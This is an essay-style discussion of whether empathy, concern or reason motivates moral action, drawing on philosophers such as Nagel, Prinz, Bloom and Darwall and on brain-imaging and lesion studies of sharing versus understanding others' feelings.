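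An egoist seems able to resist the question about tormenting a stranger as well. He can accept that other people's pain is as real as his, and that they have as much reason to avoid it as he has to avoid his own, but deny that their pain gives *him* a reason. If someone tormented him, he would hate it and try to make it stop, without thinking that his tormentor ought to care. Most people would feel resentment, and Nagel's argument seems to show that they would be inconsistent if they took the egoist's position, but it doesn't show that every rational person must feel that resentment.

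Nagel later retreated from this view. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he thought that someone who longs to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to do so without anyone else having a reason to help. He still thought that everyone has a reason to relieve pain, because my pain seems no less dreadful when I set aside whose it is. If the patient who refuses blood were in pain, this argument would give the nurse a reason to relieve it. But the patient's wish to keep to her faith seems more like the wish to climb Kilimanjaro, and the argument from pain doesn't show how much weight the nurse should give that wish.

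Korsgaard thinks Nagel went wrong earlier, by treating reasons as reasons to bring something about. In her view, we can say that suffering is bad for everyone *because* it is bad for the sufferer, without supposing that it is bad in itself. She thinks people come to share reasons through their relations, including friendship, community and common humanity. This leaves more room for aims like the patient's, but it also makes the reason depend on an attitude towards other people that a callous person may lack.

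Thomas tries to revive Nagel's original conclusion. He imagines an observer who knows everything about two people, A and B, including what it is like to be each of them. If the observer became A, he would learn nothing new, so Thomas concludes that the observer would gain no reason to favour A. A Humean could reject this, because becoming A would give the observer A's desires even if it gave him no new information.

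### May's appeal to experiments

In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May (2019) defends rationalism with evidence from psychology. He argues that much moral reasoning is quick and unconscious, as when someone watching a film works out that two characters are a couple who have just had a fight. He accepts that compassion makes people more likely to help, but thinks it often depends on an earlier judgement. He cites research in which people felt little compassion for a student who missed classes to travel with friends, and much more for one who missed them because of a car accident. A video of refugees may likewise change a viewer's mind by drawing her attention to suffering she had not fully recognised. *What Is Sentimentalism?*, a commentary on May's book, objects that he uses "inference" too broadly and that many arguments for the importance of emotion are compatible with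 his findings.

May's evidence that moral beliefs motivate people comes largely from studies of bad behaviour. In experiments by Batson and colleagues, participants could flip a coin to decide whether they or someone else would get a benefit. Among those who flipped it, the result favoured the participant about 90% of the time, far more often than chance. They also tended to rate what they had done as moral, unlike participants who didn't flip. Batson sees this as hypocrisy, a wish to look moral to oneself. May replies that this wish is itself a concern to be moral, even if self-interest has corrupted it. Someone who cared only about the benefit could have taken it without flipping the coin.

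This is reasonable evidence that people care about justifying themselves, but it doesn't show whether a moral belief can create a new desire. A standing desire to think well of oneself would explain the cheating at the coin toss equally well. May's own example of a new desire is a friend who returns from a meditation retreat convinced that he is "kind of a jerk". He boasts and seldom asks about anyone else's problems, and now he wants to change. A Humean will say that he always wanted to be a good person and has just discovered that he isn't one. May thinks we have no empirical reason to always assume such a desire.

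Humeans and many rationalists disagree about whether a desire must come before a moral belief, and brain research has not settled the question. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012), the brain's reward system seems essential to normal motivation and is probably where our basic desires arise. But this would show only that desires come before actions, which many rationalists accept.

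### Understanding without caring

A con man may know exactly what his victim fears, what she hopes for and how she will feel when her savings are gone, and use this knowledge to rob her. Pigden thinks that such a callous person need not be irrational. No fact about the victim will move him unless it engages some desire he has.

Some rationalists reply that the con man doesn't really understand. John McDowell, a philosopher who took up Nagel's argument, holds that nobody can see a situation as a virtuous person sees it and still find no reason to do what virtue requires. On this view the con man has missed something, although he could probably pass any test of empathic accuracy. But this reply seems to make being disposed to care part of what "understanding" means, which would make the claim that understanding is enough to move people true but not very informative. If understanding doesn't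 include that disposition, the con man is a counterexample.

May's position is easier to defend because he claims only that moral beliefs *can* produce desires, and normally do. He allows that this may fail to happen, either because someone doesn't fully appreciate the situation or because a disposition to act on moral beliefs has broken down, so the con man doesn't refute his claim. But May still has to explain why the same knowledge leads one person to help and another to steal, and a disposition to act on moral beliefs sounds rather like what a Humean would call a desire to do what is right. *Sociality and Solitude* offers a different answer. It agrees with Kant that morality has more to do with valuing people as persons than with feeling their pain, but traces this to human nature instead of pure reason. On this view, the nurse could respect her patient without sharing her feelings, and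 the con man would lack something other than knowledge or logic.

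## The view that concern or other moral emotions do the work

If the con man who robs a trusting woman does not lack knowledge or logic, he may lack concern for her or feel no guilt about stealing. Some philosophers and psychologists think that feelings such as concern and guilt move people to act morally. Many of them agree with Hume that morality depends on emotion, but they deny that the emotion has to be shared with someone else.

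### Prinz's case against empathy

In *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) accepts Hume's idea that to judge an act wrong is to feel disapproval of it, but thinks Hume was mistaken about where that feeling comes from. He defines empathy as feeling an emotion that we take another person to have. He argues that empathy is not a component or a necessary cause of moral judgement, and that it is neither a reliable guide to what is right nor the motive for doing it.

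When a passer-by pays a stranded stranger's bus fare, the stranger is grateful and the passer-by may feel some pity, but an onlooker who approves feels admiration, which is a different emotion from either. Similarly, someone who hears about a robbery is angry with the robber, while the victim may mostly be frightened. Prinz argues that the hearer needn't be sharing the victim's anger, since we are angry on hearing that a pickpocket has taken a woman's purse even if she hasn't noticed and so isn't angry herself. If the robbery victim is angry too, she already disapproves of what the robber did, so sharing her anger would only pass on a disapproval that began without empathy.

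Prinz also rejects Slote's view that to disapprove of someone is to feel chilled by their lack of warmth. A recovering paedophile may empathise with another paedophile and still condemn what he does. We also fail to empathise with people whose tastes differ from ours, but we don't blame them for their tastes.

Prinz argues against the claim that empathy is a necessary cause by pointing to cases in which the victim is oneself. If someone steals my bicycle, I am outraged, but it makes little sense to say that I am empathising with myself. A defender of empathy might say that my outrage becomes moral only when I consider how theft affects other people. Prinz thinks it is enough that I see the act as *stealing*, because people learn to despise stealing itself and don't need to think about the suffering it causes.

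In other cases there is no victim, or none who comes to mind. Many people condemn consensual incest between adult siblings without being able to say who suffers. Someone may feel contempt for a person who sprays graffiti in a public park, even if the neighbours like it. Tax evasion harms people, but so indirectly that nobody pictures them. *Is Empathy Necessary for Morality?*, a companion paper that *Not By Empathy Alone* quotes, adds the case of killing an innocent person for his organs. Empathy with the five patients the organs would save might make the killing seem right, yet most people judge it wrong. The Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood could be another example, as she may refuse partly because she thinks of how guilty she would feel if she accepted it.

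These cases seem to refute the claim that every moral judgement requires empathy at the time. They don't refute Masto's claim that some judgements do. Prinz himself accepts that empathy sometimes draws our attention to a wrong we would have missed, such as a hurtful remark. But the listener could also have told the speaker that he was hurt, and she would still have to ask whether the remark was wrong, since he might have taken offence out of prejudice. Prinz also raises Hume's problem of distance. If we blamed people in proportion to our empathy, we would blame a friend's rude husband more than a distant dictator.

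Prinz cites research in which empathy made people help only when helping required little sacrifice. He thinks that guilt, anger and the pleasure of giving are stronger motives. Guilt may lead members of a majority to support a minority's cause even if they find it hard to empathise with the minority. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, point out that treating empathy as a weak motive is hard to reconcile with Prinz's objection that people who empathised with a patient in an experiment moved her up a waiting list, ahead of others who needed treatment more. If empathy can make people do that, it isn't a weak motive, though it may be a bad one.

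### Whether anger and guilt do better

Prinz thinks anger has an important advantage over empathy because it can be directed at a kind of action, whereas empathy connects one individual with another. People can therefore be outraged by genocide without picturing any of the dead. He recommends focusing on the type of action and trying not to think about particular victims.

People can learn to be outraged by almost anything, including, as Persson and Savulescu mention, working on Sundays and consensual homosexual acts. We would probably explain why this outrage is misplaced by saying that these acts harm nobody, which means we are thinking about victims again. Prinz cites conservatives whose disgust moves them to campaign against gay marriage as evidence that moral emotions can motivate people without empathy. It is good evidence for that, but it also shows that disgust can be misplaced, so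 it gives little reason to replace empathy with disgust. Anger is also of little use after an earthquake, when people need help and nobody is to blame.

Anger can be as partial as empathy. Isern-Mas and Gomila (2019) argue in *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* that emotions respond to particular situations and do not apply a universal rule, so Prinz needs to explain why partiality disqualifies empathy but not anger. Prinz suggests that anger may be partial because empathy has biased it. This would explain why people are angrier about crimes against their neighbours, but not why they are angriest about wrongs done to themselves, which Prinz insists involve no empathy.

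Persson and Savulescu also object to guilt as a motive, because someone who expects to feel guilty about an act must already think it wrong, and so already has a motive to avoid it. This objection seems weaker. Prinz thinks that judging an act wrong is a matter of feeling, and that guilt is one of those feelings, so he doesn't need guilt to be a motive separate from the judgement.

### Bloom's spotlight

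The psychologist Paul Bloom wants to replace empathy with compassion and reasoning. In *Is empathy overrated?* (2017), an extract from his book *Against Empathy*, he compares empathy to a spotlight, which helps direct aid to someone in need but leaves everyone outside the beam in the dark. People also tend to point it at those who are close, attractive or similar to themselves.

Bloom's other main complaint is that empathy is insensitive to numbers. He asks the reader to feel the pain of someone who is having a hard time, then of a second person at the same time, then of ten people, and then of a million. He says we can value a million lives but can't empathise with more than one or two people at once.

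In 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. Strangers sent so many toys that the town had to recruit hundreds of volunteers to store them, and people in much poorer places sent money. More schoolchildren were murdered in Chicago that year, but Bloom, a white professor from Connecticut, admits he had never thought about them until he looked up the figure.

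He also imagines that a faulty vaccine has made eight-year-old Rebecca Smith extremely ill. People who watch her suffer will want to stop the vaccination programme. In his example, though, stopping it would cause a dozen other children to die. Nobody can say which children they would be, so there is nobody to empathise with. Anyone who sees that the programme should continue must be relying on something other than empathy.

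This seems right, but it shows only that empathy can't make the comparison. Someone who concludes that a dozen deaths are worse than one still needs a motive to act on it. Bloom accepts that empathy can motivate kindness, but he prefers what he calls "a more diffuse compassion", together with intelligence and self-control. A parent who makes a child sit still for an injection causes some pain now for the child's later good. Bloom thinks love and compassion make this possible, while sharing the child's fear makes it harder.

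In *Empathy and Its Discontents*, a journal article published the same year, Bloom calls compassion "a better prod to moral action". Västfjäll, Erlandsson and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on the article, agree that empathy is a poor guide but doubt that compassion is a better one. They complain that Bloom defines empathy clearly but compassion inconsistently, once as a wish for others to do well and elsewhere as a more distanced love and kindness. They also object to his evidence. Bloom blames empathy for people's tendency to give more to one child with a name and a face than to many statistical victims, but Västfjäll and colleagues say the research found that *compassion* fell as the number of victims rose.

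Bloom could answer that he recommends compassion guided by reasoning, so it doesn't matter much if compassion alone is insensitive to the number of people affected. But then he ought to compare that with empathy guided by reasoning.

### Concern for someone's own sake

The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives a clearer account of what Bloom may have in mind. For Darwall, empathising with someone means taking up her standpoint and feeling as she does, or as she should. People can do this out of curiosity or even cruelty. A torturer who vividly imagines his victim's pain may know better how to increase it, and enjoy it more. Sympathy, by contrast, is the response of someone who cares about the victim. It is a feeling about a threat to her good and includes wanting the threat removed for her sake.

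In *Welfare's Normativity*, Darwall says that when we care for a person, we want his good for his sake as well as for its own sake. Suppose a nurse wants there to be as much happiness in the world as possible. She wants the happiness of a patient's frightened daughter for its own sake, but she would be just as content if someone else became equally happy instead. A nurse who cares about the daughter would not be as content with that outcome.

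Sympathy can conflict with what the other person feels. A drug addict may be euphoric after a dose. Prinz, who also thinks concern has advantages over empathy, says that empathy might make us share the addict's joy, whereas concern makes us worry. Similarly, a deeply depressed man may feel that he is worthless, but a friend who cares about him won't agree. Darwall distinguishes a person's good from what she herself holds to be good, so on his account sympathy can also conflict with what she values. A nurse may therefore sympathise with the Witness and still wish that she would take the blood.

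The example of the torturer shows that sharing a feeling isn't enough for concern, but it leaves open whether people could be concerned about others if they had never shared anyone's feelings.

### Nichols's concern mechanism

Nichols, whose proposal Denham criticised, thinks that concern needs very little understanding of other minds. In *Mindreading and the Core Architecture of Moral Psychology*, he looks for an explanation of helping that would cover both children and adults. In one of his examples, a 15-month-old boy brings his teddy bear and security blanket to a crying friend. In another, a 1974 experiment, adults walking past a room heard a man cry out and saw him collapse, apparently from an electric shock. All of them offered help when he was clear of the equipment, and over 90% did so even when he was still touching it.

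If these adults had only caught the man's distress, they could have got rid of it by walking away, as one might leave a room where bad music is playing. Nichols suggests that they stayed because they believed that the man was in distress, and they would have gone on believing it after they left. He therefore proposes a "Concern Mechanism" that works in two steps:

1. The observer forms a belief that attributes distress to someone, such as "that man is in pain".
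2. The belief produces a feeling that motivates the observer to help.

The observer needs to be able to recognise distress, but doesn't need to imagine being the other person or to realise that that person may have different beliefs and wishes.

Nichols's main evidence comes from small children. In one study, mothers whom researchers had trained as observers reported that their children responded with concern to 9% of the everyday distress they saw at 13–15 months, and to 25% at around two years. Yet children under four usually fail a test in which a puppet called Maxi leaves some chocolate in a box, his mother moves it while he is out, and the child has to say where he will look for it. The boy with the teddy bear seems to want to help, but he offers what would comfort *him*. Davidov and colleagues (2020), in *Caring babies*, likewise note that a child may feel concern and not know what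 to do about it. (Nichols also argues that autistic children have concern despite poor perspective-taking, while psychopaths have the reverse.)

These children may understand more than Nichols thinks. Roessler and Perner (2015) describe recent work in which researchers credit children in their second year with complex abilities to understand other minds, partly because the children help and comfort so well. We might also expect the teddy bear from a child who had imagined how *he* would feel if he were crying. Nichols thinks that children of this age can't yet use imagination to understand others, but failing to work out Maxi's false belief is weaker evidence against imagine-self than against imagine-other.

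Nichols also leaves open what the feeling in the second step is. It might be a distinct emotion of sympathy, with its own facial expression, or it might be sorrow at the other person's sorrow. In support of the second possibility, he cites a study in which sad faces predicted adults' helping better than sympathetic ones did. If the feeling is sorrow, his mechanism works through affective empathy, and he disagrees with Denham much less than he appears to.

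In *Feeling for others*, Maibom questions whether concern is necessary. She argues from clinical cases that people who can feel neither empathy nor sympathy may still be motivated not to harm others. That would be a problem for the view that all moral motivation comes from concern, but not for Prinz, who can appeal to other emotions.

### Empathy guided by reflection

Persson and Savulescu accept most of what Bloom says against empathy, but think we should discipline empathy rather than try to do without it. They understand empathy as an act of imagination. When we empathise with a man who has hit his thumb with a hammer, we imagine being him and feeling the pain, but we don't feel it in our own thumb. We often do this automatically, but we can also do it deliberately, so we can use reasoning to decide whose feelings to imagine.

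Persson and Savulescu begin with a person's concern for his own future. A smoker may hardly be able to picture having lung cancer in thirty years, but he can recognise that the suffering will be just as real when it comes. He can then try to imagine it, which may help him stop smoking. We can do the same for people whose appearance repels us, once we realise that their appearance doesn't make their suffering matter less. For a large group, Persson and Savulescu recommend imagining the suffering of one member and reminding ourselves that each of the others suffers as much. They admit that our concern will still not grow in proportion to the size of the group. Peterson, in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?*, similarly replies to Bloom and Prinz that empathy is better understood as a virtue than a fixed trait.

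This is a good answer to the claim that empathy can only be a spotlight. But when we remind ourselves that a thousand other people are suffering equally, we take account of the numbers because of the reminder rather than our empathy, and Bloom could recommend the same reminder to someone who feels compassion.

Persson and Savulescu therefore also need their claim that without empathy we might not be concerned about anyone. They argue that compassion has the same biases as empathy, and that the obvious explanation is that compassion comes from empathy. Another explanation is that both depend on attention, which a single suffering child attracts more easily than a statistic. Persson and Savulescu also consider someone who has no time to imagine anything before she grabs a pedestrian about to step in front of a bus. They suggest that she acquired a habit of helping by empathising in the past.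 This is plausible but difficult to test, because a defender of empathy could say it about almost any case of helping without empathy.

The two sides are closer than the title of Bloom's book suggests. Persson and Savulescu grant that it may be best to devise fair policies without empathy, and doubt only that people would be motivated enough to follow them. They also quote Bloom's remark that if he could genetically engineer a child, he would be wary of removing its empathy, but would make sure that reasoning could override it.

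### How much of the dispute is about words

Pope, a theologian who reviewed Bloom's book, thinks it is provocative because of how Bloom uses "empathy". Most people use the word for caring in general, and Pope wonders whether anyone really believes that we must feel what others feel to be good. Hume and Slote come close to believing this about moral judgement, so Prinz at least has real opponents.

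Isern-Mas and Gomila similarly complain that Prinz requires too exact a match between two people's feelings, and so shows only that emotional contagion is unnecessary, which almost everyone would accept. This is partly right. On Hoffman's looser definition, someone who is angry on behalf of the woman with the missing purse would be empathising with her, even though she isn't angry yet. But Prinz is arguing against more than contagion, since he requires the observer to take the other person to have the emotion. The looser definition also doesn't cover the graffiti that nobody minds, or my outrage about my own bicycle.

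Prinz is willing to let his critics call concern "empathy", but he argues that it still couldn't be the basis of moral judgement, since we are often concerned about people *because* we think someone has wronged them. Isern-Mas and Gomila have a better objection, which does not depend on how empathy is defined. They doubt that anyone could learn to feel guilty without being able to put herself in her victim's place. If they are right, guilt, one of the emotions Prinz prefers to empathy, depends on empathy or at least on perspective-taking.

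Bloom's dispute with Persson and Savulescu is more clearly verbal. Bloom criticises affective empathy. Persson and Savulescu defend imagining what it is like to be someone else, and they deny that this involves having the other person's feeling. Such imagining is a vivid form of imagine-other perspective-taking, which Bloom could accept as a way of arousing compassion.

Bloom and his critics still disagree about whether people would go on caring about others without empathy. In a reply to critics in Boston Review, Bloom says the idea that compassion and empathy come as "a package" is almost surely mistaken. Volk, Brazil and Dane report that among adolescents, caring about other people's feelings predicted helping better than sharing or understanding those feelings did. This fits Bloom's view, but the data are self-reports. Experiments that train people in compassion are more informative,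 because researchers can compare the same people's responses before and after the training.

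## Whether sharing and understanding are separate in the brain

People usually share, understand and care at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of these motivates them. Neuroscientists have tried to separate the three by looking for each in the brain.

A popular view is that the brain has two systems. Shamay-Tsoory (2011), in *The Neural Bases for Empathy*, distinguishes an emotional system, which supports contagion and recognising emotions, from a cognitive system for understanding another person's perspective. Stietz and colleagues also think affective empathy and perspective-taking use different networks. They largely agree with Shamay-Tsoory about where understanding takes place, but agree less about where sharing does. She emphasises the inferior frontal gyrus, towards the side of the forehead, while they emphasise two regions that respond to pain.

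Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen to estimate where the brain is more active. Researchers compare activity during a task that involves the mental process they are studying with activity during a similar task that does not.

### The experiment with couples

In *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain*, Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2004) tested 16 couples. Each woman lay in the scanner with her partner beside it. Sometimes she received a painful electric shock, and sometimes he did. A symbol on a screen showed who received the shock, so she knew about his pain without seeing his face.

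The anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex were active in both cases. The anterior insula is the front of a fold hidden in the side of the brain, and the cingulate cortex runs along the inner surface, where the two halves meet. Many researchers now call the part that responds to pain the midcingulate cortex. Other regions, including the posterior insula and the sensorimotor cortex, were active only when the woman herself was in pain.

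Lockwood (2016), in *The anatomy of empathy*, explains that the somatosensory regions carry information about a pain's location and strength, whereas the insula and cingulate are more involved in how unpleasant it is. Singer and colleagues concluded that people share the unpleasantness of another person's pain but not the sensation. This conclusion fits Persson and Savulescu's example of the man who hits his thumb with a hammer.

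Women with higher scores on empathy questionnaires also had stronger brain responses to their partners' pain, which suggested that this activity measured empathy. But 16 people are too few to establish such a correlation, and one of the questionnaires was Davis's scale for concern, which has no questions about shared feeling. The research on political ideology mentioned earlier found almost no correlation between that scale and brain responses to others' pain.

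### What the regions seem to do

The main pathway carrying pain signals from the spinal cord reaches the posterior insula but apparently not the anterior insula. Lockwood adds that electrical stimulation of the posterior insula makes people feel pain or warmth, while stimulation further forward does not. So activity in the anterior insula probably reflects how bad something feels, or how much it matters, more than pain itself.

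Part of the cingulate cortex connects directly to the spinal cord, and stimulating this part moves the limbs. Its activity may therefore partly reflect getting ready to act, for instance by pulling a hand away. A neighbouring part seems more social. In an experiment Lockwood describes, monkeys saw cues that predicted a reward for themselves or for another monkey, and a larger share of neurons in this part than in nearby regions responded to the other monkey's rewards. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, a review of research on shared emotion, cites recordings of single human neurons that were active both when the person felt pain and when he or she saw someone else in pain. These recordings are more direct evidence of sharing than a scan, which averages over many neurons, but surgeons can make them in only a few patients.

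The anterior insula and midcingulate cortex also belong to the salience network, which is active when something important happens and people need to attend to it. A partner's electric shock is important whether or not one shares the pain, so activity in these regions may not reflect shared pain.

The temporoparietal junction lies above and behind the ear, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Researchers usually study it with stories about false beliefs. In one, John tells Emily that his car is a Porsche. It is really a Ford, but Emily knows nothing about cars and believes him. Participants say what she will think when she sees it. In the comparison story, the wind blows an apple off a tree after it has been photographed but before the photograph is developed, and participants say where the apple is in the picture. Both stories require people to keep an outdated or false version of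 the facts in mind, but only Emily's is about what a person believes. The temporoparietal junction is more active for stories like hers.

There is also some causal evidence. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, a review from March 2026, reports that disrupting the right temporoparietal junction with magnetic pulses makes people's moral judgements less sensitive to what others intended. It also concludes that stimulation changes perspective-taking more reliably than affective empathy, perhaps because perspective-taking is more deliberate. A simpler explanation is that magnetic pulses reach the temporoparietal junction, which is close to the skull, more easily than the anterior insula, which is much deeper.

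### Combining the scans

A typical scanning study has a few dozen participants at most, so researchers pool the results. Schurz, Radua and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a Hierarchical Model of Social Cognition*, combined 188 studies with 4,207 participants. They included studies of both empathy and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out other people's mental states, and sorted them into eleven types by what participants had to do. They then calculated an average map of brain activity for each type and used an algorithm to group the maps that were most alike. Three groups emerged:

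- Mainly cognitive (57 studies): following stories about false beliefs, judging people's character traits, and playing strategic games against another person.
- Mainly affective (73 studies): watching people in pain, looking at emotional expressions, sharing emotions or pain, and the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test.
- Mixed (58 studies): judging how people feel in a particular situation, reasoning about emotions, predicting what a cartoon character will do next, and interpreting animated shapes that seem to interact.

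The groups were fairly stable. When Schurz and colleagues repeated the analysis 5,000 times, each time leaving out one random study of each type, most task types stayed in the same group more than 90% of the time. They found no regions that specifically linked the cognitive and affective groups, although each shared some regions with the mixed group.

This is good evidence that sharing and understanding differ in the brain, but the difference is partly one of degree. Maliske, Schurz and Kanske (2023), in *Interactions within the social brain*, later counted the studies that reported activity within two centimetres of particular points. They found 38 studies of cognitive tasks and 20 of affective tasks for the left temporoparietal junction, and 12 cognitive and 28 affective for the left insula. Both regions were therefore active in a fair number of studies of both kinds.

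The tasks also differ in ways that have little to do with empathy. People mostly read or reason about someone absent in the cognitive tasks, and look at faces or injured bodies in the affective ones. The comparison tasks remove some of this difference, though probably not all. Schurz and colleagues did not test for publication bias, so the maps may exaggerate the regions that researchers expected to find.

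Some psychologists use the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test to measure cognitive empathy, but the brain activity it produces is more like that of someone looking at emotional faces than that of someone thinking about Emily and the Porsche.

Perspective-taking may involve more than one process. Healey and Grossman (2018), in *Cognitive and Affective Perspective-Taking*, compared inferring what people *think* with inferring what they *feel*, which doesn't require sharing the feeling. Both engaged the temporoparietal junction. But inferring feelings also engaged the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, while inferring thoughts engaged areas higher up and further to the side. They cite an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of one of these areas impaired people's ability to infer thoughts but not feelings. A nurse could therefore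 be good at working out what her patient believes about blood but fail to recognize that the patient is lonely.

### Whether one ability predicts the other

Two networks could be separate and still develop together, so that people who share feelings strongly also understand others well. Philipp Kanske and colleagues designed the EmpaToM task to measure both abilities in the same person. Participants watch short videos of people describing upsetting or neutral events in their lives. After each video, they rate how they themselves feel and answer a multiple-choice question. Some questions require them to work out what the speaker thinks, while others require only reasoning about facts. Participants score high on empathy if they feel much worse after the upsetting videos than after the neutral ones, and high on perspective-taking if they correctly answer the questions about the speaker's thoughts.

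Kanske and colleagues gave the EmpaToM task to 178 people in 2016 and found that empathy and the ability to understand others' thoughts were unrelated. Maliske and colleagues report that this was true of brain activity as well as behaviour. According to Stietz and colleagues, strong empathisers are not necessarily better at understanding others, and people who understand others well are not necessarily more empathic. They also describe a study in which older adults did worse than younger ones on the task's questions about thoughts, although their empathy was intact.

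I would expect a fairly low correlation even if the abilities were related, because one score comes from people's ratings of their own feelings and the other from right and wrong answers. As the first section described, self-reports and tests agree poorly even when they are meant to measure the same thing. Feeling bad after a sad video could also reflect personal distress or concern. Still, the results count against the idea of a single talent for empathy. The nurse who is most shaken by a daughter's fear may not understand what the daughter is afraid of any better than other nurses do.

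### Patients with brain damage

Brain scans show which regions are active during a task, but not which ones people need to do it. Studies of brain damage can help identify the necessary regions. If damage to one region impairs sharing but spares understanding, and damage to another does the reverse, neuroscientists call the result a double dissociation. This is stronger evidence that the two are separate than a single impairment, which might occur just because one task is harder.

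Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry (2009), in *Two systems for empathy*, looked for this pattern in 30 patients. Eleven had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, eight to the inferior frontal gyrus, and eleven to regions further back. The patients and 34 healthy participants filled in Davis's questionnaire and did two tests. In one, they named emotions from photographs of eyes. The other used stories in which one person moves an object while another secretly watches, and participants had to say what the first person believes the second person thinks.

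Patients with ventromedial damage did badly on the stories and reported less perspective-taking, but recognised emotions normally. Patients with inferior frontal damage had trouble recognising emotions, but did normally on the stories and reported normal perspective-taking. If people could understand others only by first sharing their feelings, the second group should have done badly on the stories too. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues conclude that the systems for sharing feelings and for understanding others can work independently.

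However, the measure of emotional empathy is a serious weakness. It averaged Davis's scales for concern and personal distress, neither of which measures shared feeling. The groups did not differ significantly in concern, and the patients with inferior frontal damage differed from the others only in distress. So the study may have found that these patients are bad at recognising emotions and react unusually to emergencies, not that they are unable to share what others feel.

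Scores meant to measure the same ability also hardly agreed. Perspective-taking on the questionnaire correlated only .20 with the stories, and concern correlated .02 with recognising emotions. Most of the patients had head injuries, which can cause damage that scans miss. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues accept that either kind of damage may have affected both abilities to some extent.

None of the groups consisted of patients with damage to the anterior insula or the temporoparietal junction, the regions that matter most in the scanning studies. When Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues picked out seven patients with damage in and around the temporal lobe, including areas near the junction, these patients were also worse at the stories, but they did not report less perspective-taking. The double dissociation is therefore stronger evidence that there are two systems than evidence of where they are in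 the brain.

### Whether the same region means the same feeling

Singer and colleagues found activity in the same brain regions when women were in pain and when their partners were. The same region can be active for different reasons, so this doesn't show that the women felt anything like their partners' pain.

The most direct support comes from experiments with fake painkillers. In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation suggest that empathy for pain is grounded in self pain* (2015), Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues scanned 102 people, some of whom had taken a placebo they believed was a painkiller. The placebo reduced their own pain. It also reduced their reported empathy for another person who was receiving shocks, and the activity in their anterior insula and midcingulate cortex. In a second experiment with 50 people, they used naltrexone, a drug that blocks the brain's natural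 opioids. It stopped the placebo from reducing either people's own pain or their empathy.

If empathy for pain had nothing to do with one's own pain, a fake painkiller should not affect it. But the participants may have used their own pain to judge the other person's. Someone who finds a shock mild can reasonably infer that it is mild for others too. This imagine-self perspective-taking would produce the same results, including the effect of naltrexone. In a follow-up study, *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect* (2021), Rütgen and colleagues found that the placebo also made unpleasant touch less unpleasant, whether participants felt it themselves or empathized with someone else who did. Naltrexone did not reverse this effect, so people's responses to others' pain may involve something specific to pain.

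Krishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, found evidence against the idea that the brain represents other people's pain the way it represents our own. They gave people painful heat and also showed them pictures of injuries. For each kind of pain, they trained a statistical model to find the pattern of activity across the brain that best predicted how intense the experience was, rather than looking at which regions were active. Each pattern perfectly distinguished high from low pain of its own kind in people it had not been trained on, but did no better than chance at predicting the other kind.

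This seems to conflict with the research that Stietz and colleagues cite, in which activity during one's own pain did predict activity during another's. But those studies looked at patterns within the insula and cingulate, while Krishnan and colleagues looked at the brain more broadly. Perhaps the patterns within these regions reflect the unpleasantness that both experiences share, and the rest of the brain responds differently to a burn and a picture of one.

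*Walking a fine line* describes a study of people born unable to feel pain, whose anterior insula and midcingulate cortex were still active when they saw others in pain. They cannot have been reliving their own pain, because they had never felt any. *Pain suffering and the self* adds that pictures of injuries distress such patients, and suggests that thinking about what others are going through can cause this distress. They might still share the unpleasantness, since they know what it is like to be upset, but the activity could also come from a reaction of their own.

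*Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?*, a meta-analysis of brain-scanning studies, also found activity in the anterior insula and midcingulate cortex when people empathised with unpleasant states other than pain. Empathy for pain produced more activity in parts of both regions, and no region was more active for the other states. Activity in these regions is therefore weak evidence that someone is sharing pain specifically.

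The general problem is what neuroscientists call reverse inference, which means working backwards from brain activity to a mental state. Suppose the anterior insula is active 90% of the time when people share someone's pain, and 60% of the time when they watch someone in pain without sharing it. (I have made these numbers up.) If we begin by thinking there is a 50% chance that a nurse is sharing her patient's pain, Bayes' theorem gives the chance after we see the activity:

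(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6

The scan has raised the probability only from 50% to 60%. If the region were active just 10% of the time without sharing, the same scan would raise it to 90%. Activity is strong evidence of a mental state only if it rarely occurs without that state, and the anterior insula is active in many situations.

### How the networks work together

People often have to understand a situation before they can share a feeling about it. Stietz and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of empathy for pain that compared two kinds of experiment. Regions associated with perspective-taking were active when participants saw only a symbol, as in the experiment with couples, but not when they saw pictures of injuries. Presumably participants had to work out what the symbol meant for the other person. Hume's claim that we infer other people's passions from their causes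 or effects fits the experiments with symbols better than those with pictures.

Empathizing with emotional suffering also seems to require more understanding than empathizing with physical pain. *Ideological values are parametrically associated with empathy neural response to vicarious suffering* cites research in which empathy for someone going through a divorce or bereavement used a different brain network from empathy for someone with an injured hand or leg. The network for emotional suffering largely overlapped with the one for theory of mind. Most of the famous experiments tested empathy for physical pain, so they may make sharing look more independent of understanding than it is when a nurse comforts a frightened daughter.

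In very emotional situations, sharing another person's feelings can interfere with understanding their thoughts. Kanske and colleagues found that people were worse at working out what speakers in videos thought when the videos were upsetting. Their analysis suggested that activity in the anterior insula was inhibiting the temporoparietal junction. Stietz and colleagues think this inhibition may be useful in an emergency that requires immediate action. It would be less useful to a nurse who needs to understand why a dying patient is refusing blood.

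Understanding can also correct a first reaction. Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety asked people to empathise with patients who felt no pain during surgical procedures but found a soft touch painful. When participants considered the soft touch, the insula and cingulate were active, much as they were for ordinary pain. When they considered a procedure that would have been unpleasant for them but not for the patient, regions involved in self-control and in distinguishing oneself from others were active. The participants apparently had to put aside what they would have felt themselves, moving from imagine-self to imagine-other.

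One of the regions involved in self-control was the right inferior frontal cortex, but Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues treat the inferior frontal gyrus as the core of the system for catching emotions. Both interpretations could be right, since the region is large and does many things. Still, the difference shows how much a theory can depend on which function researchers assign to a region.

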